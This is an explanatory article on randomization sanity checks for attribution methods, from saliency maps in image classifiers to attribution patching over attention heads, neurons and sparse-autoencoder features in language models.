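# Randomization sanity checks for attribution to attention heads, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

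## What are attribution to internal components and randomization tests?

Attribution methods score each part of a neural network's input, or each part of the network itself, by how much it contributed to a particular output. Many early methods explained image classifiers by scoring pixels and showing the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. Researchers now apply much the same calculation to the internal components of language models. A randomization test checks an attribution method by replacing what the model has learned with noise, running the method again and comparing the two sets of scores. If they barely differ, the original scores cannot have depended much on what the model learned.

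### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the "residual stream". After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

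A layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position in the text, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses the weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The MLP handles one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. A neuron is one of the numbers that come out of the non-linear function. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, though some papers apply the word to any coordinate of any vector inside the model.

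Neurons are hard to interpret, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is the reason for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate, small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model, activations being the values its parts take on a given text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

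where x is an activation vector from the language model, each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction present in x, b is a constant and ε(x) is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Training pushes the error down while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. One entry of this dictionary, with its direction and its activation value, is an SAE feature. The dictionaries are large: the ones Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small open model, have 64 times as many features as the vectors have dimensions. Marks and colleagues then treat the features, along with the error terms, as if they were parts of the language model's own computation, so that they can score a feature the way they would score a neuron.

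Attention heads, MLP layers, neurons and SAE features are components, meaning internal parts of a model that can be scored. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Some scores are easy to compute because components affect the residual stream only by adding to it. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum of terms, one per head and one per MLP, plus a term for the original token, and each term can serve as a score. But such a score covers only what the component adds directly to the logits. A head in an early layer may matter mostly because later layers use its output, and measuring that effect requires changing the head and observing what happens.

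### Activation patching

The standard way to attribute a model's output to an internal component is activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with the value it had on a different prompt, runs the rest of the model as usual, and measures how much the output changes. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" as the output metric.

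To patch one attention head, we first run the corrupted prompt, which is about the Colosseum, and store the head's activation. We then run the clean prompt twice, first unchanged and then with the stored activation in place of the head's own, and compare the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the patch had an effect of −3, and the head evidently carries information about which landmark the sentence is about. If the lead stays at 4, the patch made no difference to the answer.

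The score always depends on which two prompts are contrasted. Here, both sentences name a landmark and call for a city, so a component that only helps the model predict that a city comes next should have about the same activation on both, and patching it should change little.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, to find which activations are enough to restore "Paris". Zhang and Nanda use this direction, while Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patch corrupted values into the clean run, as in the example above. The two directions can produce different results for the same component, so it is useful to check which one a paper used.

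Activation patching takes a lot of compute because it requires a separate run of the model for each component and each pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each token.

### Attribution patching, the gradient estimate

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching that uses gradients instead of a separate run for each component. Nanda introduced it for language models in *Attribution Patching*.

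Hold the clean prompt fixed and think of the metric m as a function of a single component's activation a, with everything after that component recomputed. Activation patching measures $m(a_{corr}) - m(a_{clean})$ exactly. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

$$m(a_{corr}) = m(a_{clean}) + (a_{corr} - a_{clean})\cdot\nabla_a m(a_{clean}) + \text{terms of second order and higher}$$

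Drop the higher terms, move $m(a_{clean})$ to the left, and what remains is the attribution patching score:

$$\text{score} = (a_{corr} - a_{clean})\cdot\nabla_a m(a_{clean})$$

The score is how much patching would change the component's activation, multiplied by how sensitive the metric is to that component. Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0.5 on the Colosseum prompt, and the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron is 0.8. The score is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2, so patching this neuron should reduce the lead of "Paris" by about 1.2. An attention head's activation is a vector, so the product becomes a dot product, and researchers usually sum the results over token positions.

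Attribution patching is faster than patching components one at a time because backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. Scoring every component then takes only two forward passes more, one for the clean activations and one for the corrupted ones. Nanda estimated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, since a backward pass uses roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

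Attribution patching relies on a linear approximation, which is inaccurate where the metric curves between the two activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) both aim to correct this error. One common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations; Marks and colleagues use ten. Nanda recommended the plain method only for exploration, to generate hypotheses to test by other means. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter, then confirm the highest-scoring components with activation patching.

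Researchers use it anyway. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula as a single line of code for scoring the components of a circuit, the subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a given behavior. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses it to rank attention heads by their contribution to deceptive reasoning, with an honest and a deceptive continuation in place of the two prompts. Such a ranking is supposed to describe a particular trained model.

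### The same formula as gradient times input

Strip away the vocabulary of patching and the formula is an old one. Gradient times input is a saliency method that multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is, say, the brightness of one pixel and S is the classifier's score for the class "bird". Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, pointed out that this is a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. So it is a cheap stand-in for blanking out pixels one at a time, just as attribution patching is a cheap stand-in for patching components one at a time.

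When the corrupted activation is zero ($a_{corr} = 0$), the attribution patching score reduces to $-a_{clean}\cdot\nabla_a m$, which is exactly the form of gradient times input with a minus sign and a component's activation in place of the pixel. For the neuron above, that gives −1.6 instead of −1.2. The sign differs only because gradient times input estimates what the value contributes, while patching estimates the effect of removing it.

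| Method | What it scores | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | an input value x | x · gradient | output now, minus output with x at zero |
| Attribution patching | a component's activation a | (corrupted a − clean a) · gradient | metric after the patch, minus metric before |
| Attribution patching to zero | a component's activation a | −(clean a) · gradient | metric with a at zero, minus metric before |

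Marks and colleagues set the patch value to 0 for single texts with no natural contrast. They do this both in the plain formula, which then becomes exactly this one, and in the integrated-gradients version that they use in their experiments. The resemblance also holds when the patch value isn't 0. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, compares a real image with a counterfactual one of another class. Its pixel scores have the same form as attribution patching, since each is the difference between the two images times the gradient at one of them.

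The gradient gives the effect of adding one more unit of an input, so multiplying it by the input gives the effect of the amount actually present. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look far more important. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and only 50 into the second, the investments contribute 1,050 and 500, so the first contributes more.

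That advantage is also the weak point, because when a saliency map multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, only the gradient depends on the model. The pixel values are the same for every network, and a pixel with value zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient. A map of these products can therefore look like the picture even when the gradients are noise.

### The two randomization tests

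*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this kind of failure. The model randomization test compares a method's explanation of the trained model with its explanation after random numbers have replaced some or all of the weights. The tester can randomize all the layers at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer down to the input. In the data randomization test, the tester trains a second model of the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compares its explanations with those of the model trained on the true labels. Both tests usually compare explanations by rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items.

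Whatever a model has learned is in its weights, so an explanation that stays the same when the weights change cannot be about what the model learned. It must reflect something that did not change, such as the input or the architecture. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes with the weights and passes the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the data test with medical scans. If a classifier is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses and its explanation does not change, the explanation showed nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. On image classifiers, several widely used saliency methods failed at least one of the tests or had mixed results.

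Attribution patching has the same form as gradient × input, one of the methods whose reliability is in doubt, which is a reason to run the same tests on it, though the results could differ. Randomizing the model's weights changes the gradient but not the input pixels, whereas for a head or neuron it changes both the gradient and the activation, because the weights produce that activation. An SAE feature also depends on a second trained network, the autoencoder, so experimenters have to decide whether to randomize that as well.

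If someone replaces a language model's weights or training labels with random ones, do the gradient scores for its attention heads, neurons and SAE features change enough to count as evidence about what the model learned?

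## What did randomization tests show about saliency maps, and how much do the tests prove?

Adebayo and colleagues ran their two tests on the plain gradient and on several methods that build on it. The gradient scores a pixel by how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients, in its version for images, averages it along a path from a blank image to the real one and then multiplies by the pixel value. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient as usual, except that it sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. (A ReLU is a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.)

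Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of small images called channels. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel, uses the averages as weights to add up the channels, and keeps the positive part of the sum. The map is coarse, so researchers often multiply it by a guided backpropagation map to get pixel-level detail. They call the product guided Grad-CAM.

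### The 2018 experiments

The largest model in the main experiments was Inception v3, which classifies images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its top five guesses include the right answer for 93.9% of test images. The other models were a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers and an MLP with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, both much smaller than Inception v3. Both classified handwritten digits from MNIST and pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST, which uses the same format. On the digits, the CNN reached 99.2% test accuracy and the MLP 98.7%.

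Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 block by block in 17 steps, starting at the output. Each step replaced the weights, biases and normalization values of one more block with random draws, until nothing learned remained. They recomputed the saliency maps after every step and compared them with the originals. They also randomized each layer separately, leaving the others intact, to see which layers a map depended on. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

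The researchers compared maps with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one on the raw scores and one on their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the means, variances and covariance of two images patch by patch. The fourth correlates the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarize the direction of edges in each small region. The researchers also compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise to find each measure's chance level. All four averages were within 0.005 of zero, so even a modest similarity between the maps of a trained and a randomized network is far above chance.

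Guided backpropagation did worst. Its maps, like those of guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed at any step, on any architecture or dataset. For example, Adebayo and colleagues tested an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's bone age from X-rays. They computed the guided backpropagation map of one X-ray with the trained network and again with all of the network's weights randomized. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used the first to check the network's reasoning.

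The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM's result was not clear-cut, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed as high as that of the two guided methods, but Adebayo and colleagues still counted its maps as sensitive to the weights.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. In both methods' maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. SSIM, the HOG measure and rank correlation on absolute values also stayed high. But when the signs were kept, rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, both methods' curves for signed rank correlation coincide with that of the plain gradient.

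For the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks on shuffled labels until each matched more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. Its gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Many signs flipped in the gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients maps, but the digit was still plain to see, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

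### Why guided backpropagation hardly changes

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyzed guided backpropagation mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, the map does not depend on the particular weights under certain conditions, especially when the weights are random Gaussian draws. Instead, the method partly rebuilds the input image. A partial copy of a bird looks like an excellent explanation of the answer "bird", which probably helped make the method popular.

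Convolution also encourages maps that look like the picture. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient of its output l at pixel (i, j) is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where the w are the filter's nine weights and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. In a uniform area, such as a clear sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradient changes only where the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and this happens mostly at edges. Here even the plain gradient works as an edge detector, and it does so with a random filter as well as a trained one.

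*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that many methods that change the rules of backpropagation lose information about the later layers on the way back to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of such methods. It starts with the network's output score and works backwards layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share of the score among its inputs according to how much they contributed. Some versions count only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices tends to turn every starting vector towards the same direction.

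A small example shows how quickly different starting points can converge. Suppose each layer multiplies the relevance by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After four layers, relevance that starts entirely on the first neuron, (1, 0), becomes (41, 40), and relevance that starts entirely on the second, (0, 1), becomes (40, 41). The results are almost the same. If the last layers of a network only determine where the relevance starts, randomizing them can't change the map much. Ordinary gradients use weights of both signs, so they don't have to converge in this way.

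### Why the input shows through in gradient times input

Gradient times input has a simpler problem, because the image itself is one of the two factors. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect by leaving out the network and multiplying an image by random vectors in place of gradients. The image's structure dominated the products, especially when most of the image was zero.

MNIST digits are mostly black background, which has the value zero. Suppose we multiply an image of 80 black pixels and 20 white ones separately by two sets of random gradients. The black pixels score zero both times, so they tie for the bottom 80 places when pixels are ranked by absolute score. The white pixels fill the top 20 places in a different random order each time. The rank correlation between the two sets of absolute scores is about 0.98, although the gradients are unrelated. If the scores keep their signs,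 a white pixel is as likely to rank near the top as near the bottom, independently in each run, and the correlation averages zero.

Photographs have few pixels at exactly zero, so the effect is weaker there. The absolute score is |x|·|g|, where x is the pixel value and g the gradient, and its logarithm is therefore log|x| + log|g|. If the gradients of the trained and the random network are independent of each other and of the image, and vary equally, the correlation between the two sets of log scores is

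$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)+\mathrm{Var}(\log|g|)}$$

The more the pixel values vary compared with the gradients, the more similar the two maps look. For a neuron or an attention head, x would be an activation, which changes with the weights, so this calculation doesn't apply directly.

### Does the sign count?

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to the use of absolute values. Their objection appeared in a 2018 note on *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier, shorter paper by Adebayo and others. Integrated gradients gives a pixel a positive score if it supports the class and a negative score if it counts against it, and comparing absolute values ignores this difference. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) discuss the note in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based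 Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* and report that integrated gradients goes from failing to passing cascading randomization once the signs are kept.

The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both signed and absolute-value maps, and its signed results agree with those of Sundararajan and Taly. Nobody disputes the numbers, but whether integrated gradients passes the test seems to depend on how people use its maps. It passes if they use the signed scores, but fails if they look at a heatmap of magnitudes or pick out the pixels with the largest absolute scores, because the absolute-value maps stayed similar after randomization.

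Rescaling raises a smaller issue of the same kind. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1. Binder and colleagues point out that this scale is unstable because it depends on the most extreme pixel, so they divide the scores by their root mean square instead. The choice can affect SSIM but not rank correlation, because dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

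### Does the verdict depend on the images?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures on the randomization tests to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained classifier highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps then agree even if the saliency method is sound. ImageNet photographs can have the same problem, since many show a single object in the middle.

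They restate the problem in the language of causal inference. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the tester uses. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. The usual remedy is to make the comparison separately for each task and then average:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

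Here S(x; M_t) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. If t ranges only over ordinary tasks, this is the 2018 test. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to restrict t to ordinary tasks, so they designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on something in the image that a random network would not single out.

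For the simplest task, they cut the bottom half off about 50% of the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. Even on whole digits, the trained network's guided backpropagation maps differ clearly from those of a random network. For another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and a second to classify the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

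They also built pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one of the two objects determines the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a mid-sized CNN, to about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but it marked both photographs for a random ResNet-18 and for a pretrained one without the fine-tuning.

These experiments show that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the model altogether. They are less helpful to someone who wants to use it on ordinary images. The bone-age map looked the same with and without training, so a doctor who has only that map can't tell whether the trained or untrained network produced it. The new evidence also relies on judging example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. The risk of misjudging them is smaller here because the right answer was known in advance.

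Yona and Greenfeld conclude that both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass once the task is suitable, so the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. According to Binder and colleagues, *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021) also found that the same method can perform very differently when the model and the task change.

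### Noise gets a good score

Binder and colleagues began by noting that occlusion tests and randomization tests give conflicting rankings of saliency methods. An occlusion test covers the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the network's confidence falls. They ran one on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), replacing each image's 30 highest-scoring regions with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found the important regions much better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did, but they had done worse than those gradient methods in the randomization test.

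One reason is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance between two maps in a patch, the other σ terms are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. When the covariance is zero, the factor is close to zero, and so is the similarity. Pure noise has zero covariance with anything independent of it. A method that ignored both the image and the network and returned random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score, and Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation.

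The gradient did best in the 2018 tests, but in deep ReLU networks it varies from pixel to pixel much as noise does. Some of the change in a gradient map after randomization may reflect what the network had learned, and some is just the difference between two noisy maps. The test can't separate the two, so Binder and colleagues reject it as a way to rank methods.

They admit that their occlusion test also has problems. A picture with blurred patches is unlike anything in the training data, and covering the regions in another way would give different measurements. The disagreement between the two tests shows that a method can do worse than others on one reasonable test and better on another, but given these problems, it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is the better method.

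### Randomizing from the output down leaves a lot in place

The other problem lies in the order of randomization. Write the network as

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

where φ stands for the early layers, which are still intact, and g for the later layers with random weights θ_R. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, then nothing after them can respond to it. A faithful map should give the lake a score near zero both before and after randomization, and this makes the two maps more alike.

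Binder and colleagues demonstrate this on VGG-16, an older CNN. They left the layers up to layer 12 unchanged, randomized the rest with five random seeds, and computed LRP maps. The maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the face and hat of the person holding it, but not the lake or the grass. The LRP map of layer 12, computed without reference to any class, already looked similar.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron in the first random layer receives n_L strong activations and n_S weak ones, each strong activation is at least K times as large as any weak one, and the weights are normal draws centred on zero. If the strong activations together push the neuron up, the probability that the weak ones contribute at least as much is no more than

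$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

With 10 strong activations, 90 weak ones and K = 10, this is about 9%. So the regions that most strongly activated the trained early layers will usually dominate the output of the random layers too. Methods such as gradient times input and LRP will correctly give these regions large scores, at least in absolute value.

Skip connections preserve even more because they add a layer's input to its output, so randomizing the layer affects only one of the two terms. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolution near the output of a ResNet-34, the LRP map for the correct class stayed largely the same. The network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes also stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. If the network still gives similar outputs, a good explanation should not change much. A transformer's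 residual stream also adds each layer's input to its output.

These arguments weaken the early steps of cascading randomization more than the last one, because by then no trained layer is left to pass anything on. Leftover trained layers therefore can't explain why guided backpropagation's bone-age map stayed the same after all the weights had changed. Binder and colleagues suggest that randomizing from the input up might work better, since it removes the strongly activated features first. They also accept the test's basic idea that changing a model's parameters should change the explanation. They would use the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, and would not compare two methods that both pass.

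### Two attempts to repair the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2023) proposed two modified versions of the model randomization test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) describes them more fully and reports experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet and on a small CNN for MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

The smooth version is meant to remove noise from the comparison. The tester averages each network's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, then compares the trained network's average with the randomized network's. On ImageNet, this made the maps from gradient-based methods considerably more similar before and after randomization, but barely changed the similarity for guided backpropagation and a positive-only version of LRP. Noise had therefore made the gradient-based methods look more sensitive to randomization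 than they were.

Noise may account for only a small part of the differences between methods in the 2018 results. Averaging over 50 copies reduced the largest SSIM gap between any two methods by roughly a tenth, from about 0.38 to about 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to about 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging over 50 copies doesn't remove all noise, so the true share could be larger, but these numbers don't show that the differences were mostly noise.

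The efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It measures how complicated each map is by sorting its scores into bins and computing the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative increase after all the weights become random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where e is the map for the trained network and ê the map for the random one. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. The idea is that a random network has nothing coherent to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

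On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. This may be partly because gradient maps are already disordered for the trained network, so randomization can't disorder them as much. If so, the new measure lowers scores for noise that raised them under the old one, and neither ranking is neutral. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a fake method that returns random scores. It ranked lower than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked below it by small margins.

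They also scored the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or the network is disturbed slightly, and clearly different results when the disturbance is severe. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, the efficient version scored highest nine times, the smooth version seven times and the original test never. But all the scores lie between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the repairs help only a little.

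The maps from all ten saliency methods changed at least slightly when the weights were randomized, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, pass a yes-or-no test for change. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 finding that guided backpropagation's maps did not change at all, unless one considers how much change is enough to pass. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold. Accepting any change would pass almost every method, while requiring zero similarity would fail faithful methods whenever the random network still responds to the same parts of the image.

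### The same failure in a vision transformer

Most of these experiments used CNNs, but *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) extends cascading randomization to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that treats image patches as tokens. Some maps kept part of their structure even after every layer had been randomized. On ViT-B/16, maps from a standard form of LRP had a rank correlation of 0.454 in magnitude with the original maps, the highest of any method on that model, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. On VGG-16, another form of LRP had a rank correlation of 0.341 and a HOG correlation of 0.457. These values are large compared with the 2018 calibration, where noise gave values within 0.005 of zero.

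The paper also describes the backward pass as a game in which relevance travels along random paths from the output to the input. The map records only how much relevance arrives at each pixel, so two very different sets of paths can produce similar maps. The paper compares the paths using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. This distance rose from the first randomized layer onward and levelled off near the value for completely random networks. It was almost unrelated to whether the maps had stayed similar, with a rank correlation across images of at most 0.19 in magnitude.

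In that case the calculation depends on the weights, but adding up the paths into a map loses that dependence. This helps locate the problem but doesn't solve it for anyone who uses the map, and the paper accepts that the map-level failure remains.

A test based on the distance between paths may also be too easy to pass, because the overlap between two distributions of paths is multiplied from layer to layer. In a simplified case where two networks overlap by 80% at each of 16 layers, the total overlap is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, and the Hellinger distance is about 0.99. Two fairly similar networks would then look almost as far apart as two unrelated ones. The early results are somewhat better than this suggests, since on every architecture the distance separates same-class image pairs from different-class pairs in at least one version of the game.

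*Playing the Network Backward* mentions attribution patching among the procedures that could inherit such failures. Researchers use attribution patching to decide which components of a language model to study, so a failure could misdirect their research, while a misleading heatmap may only misinform the person looking at it.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

When scores stay similar after randomization, the method may not depend on the model. But there are other explanations, and a tester can check most of them easily.

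| Possible reason for the similarity | How to check |
|---|---|
| The method ignores the weights | Randomize all the weights and keep the signs of the scores |
| The input dominates the product | Multiply the same input by random numbers and see how similar those products are |
| Trained layers remain below the random ones | Randomize from the input up, or randomize everything |
| Skip connections preserve the output | Compare the model's outputs before and after |
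| The input has only one thing to highlight | Use a task with two objects, where only one determines the answer |

If guided backpropagation produces the same map for an X-ray whether the network is trained or fully random, that map is not evidence about what the trained network learned, whichever explanation is right. The checks matter for the wider claim that the method is useless for every task and model.

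Passing a randomization test proves less than people often assume. An explanation of what a model learned must be sensitive to the model's weights, but that sensitivity isn't sufficient. For example, a method could seed a random number generator with the weights and give each pixel one of the resulting numbers. Changing a single weight would change every score, so the method would pass the test but explain nothing. Showing that high scores belong to the parts that drive the output requires changing those parts, by occlusion for pixels or activation patching for components, and measuring how the output changes.

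## What changes when the test is applied to components instead of pixels?

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan et al., 2021) also traces the failures of gradient times input on images to the fixed pixel values. In attribution patching, the corresponding factor is the activation change Δa (corrupted minus clean), which depends on the weights of the component and of everything below it. Whether Δa changes in the test therefore depends on which weights the tester replaces.

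The consequences below are derivations from the formula and from the structure of a transformer. The worked numbers illustrate them and are not measurements.

### Heads in a random layer are interchangeable

The top-left pixel is the same for every network, but the seventh head in layer 5 is defined by its weights, so randomizing them replaces it with a different head. In a trained model, the head might carry the name of the landmark to the end of the sentence. In a random model, its weights are drawn from the same distribution as those of the other heads in its layer.

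Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, explain why the numbering of heads and neurons is arbitrary. An attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads, each with its own weight matrices, leaves the sum unchanged. Reordering the neurons of an MLP also leaves its output unchanged if the two weight matrices are reordered to match.

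Suppose the tester draws the weights of all h heads in a layer independently from the same distribution. Every order of the heads is then equally likely, and each head has the same expected rank, (h + 1)/2. Let $r_i$ be the rank of head i by its score in the trained model and $R_i$ its rank in the random one. Then

$$E\Big[\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(R_i-\bar R)\Big]=\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\big(E[R_i]-\bar R\big)=0$$

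because $E[R_i]$ equals the mean rank $\bar R$ for every head. The sum on the left is the numerator of Spearman's rank correlation, so the expected correlation within a layer is zero.

After full randomization, the expected correlation between old and new head scores within a layer is zero for any scoring method that treats the heads alike, including very bad ones. For example, a method that scores each head by the size of its activation passes the test even though it ignores the model's output. The test works better for pixels. If a method scores each pixel by its brightness and ignores the network, its maps are identical before and after randomization, so the correlation is 1 and the method fails, as it should. Passing full randomization within a layer is therefore very weak evidence that a method for scoring heads works.

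Individual results still vary around zero. With h heads and no ties, the standard deviation of the correlation is $1/\sqrt{h-1}$, or 0.30 for 12 heads. A correlation of 0.4 in one layer of one random model could therefore easily arise by chance. Averaging over 12 such layers reduces the standard deviation to about 0.09.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models through their attention patterns, points out that individual heads can then change places only within their group. Whole groups can also swap places if their shared weights move with them, so every head still has the same expected rank, and the expected correlation is still zero. But heads that share weights may get similar scores, which makes the correlation vary more. With 32 heads in 8 groups, its standard deviation would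 be 0.18 if the heads were independent, but 0.38 if all the heads in a group had the same score.

How the tester produces the random weights also matters. Shuffling the weights within each head destroys what the head learned but keeps the size of its weights. A head with unusually large weights then still produces unusually large outputs, so the heads are no longer interchangeable. This makes the test harder, because a method that mainly measures the size of a head's output can fail it.

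### Pooling the layers can produce a high correlation

Researchers usually rank all of a model's heads together, even though heads in different layers are not interchangeable. If scores follow a similar trend with depth in the trained and the random model, that trend will raise the correlation between the two sets of scores.

In any transformer, the residual stream is likely to grow as each layer adds to it, and the normalization before each block divides the stream by its size. A write of a given size therefore tends to have less effect in a later layer. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights might still contain information about the architecture, and this depth trend would be an example.

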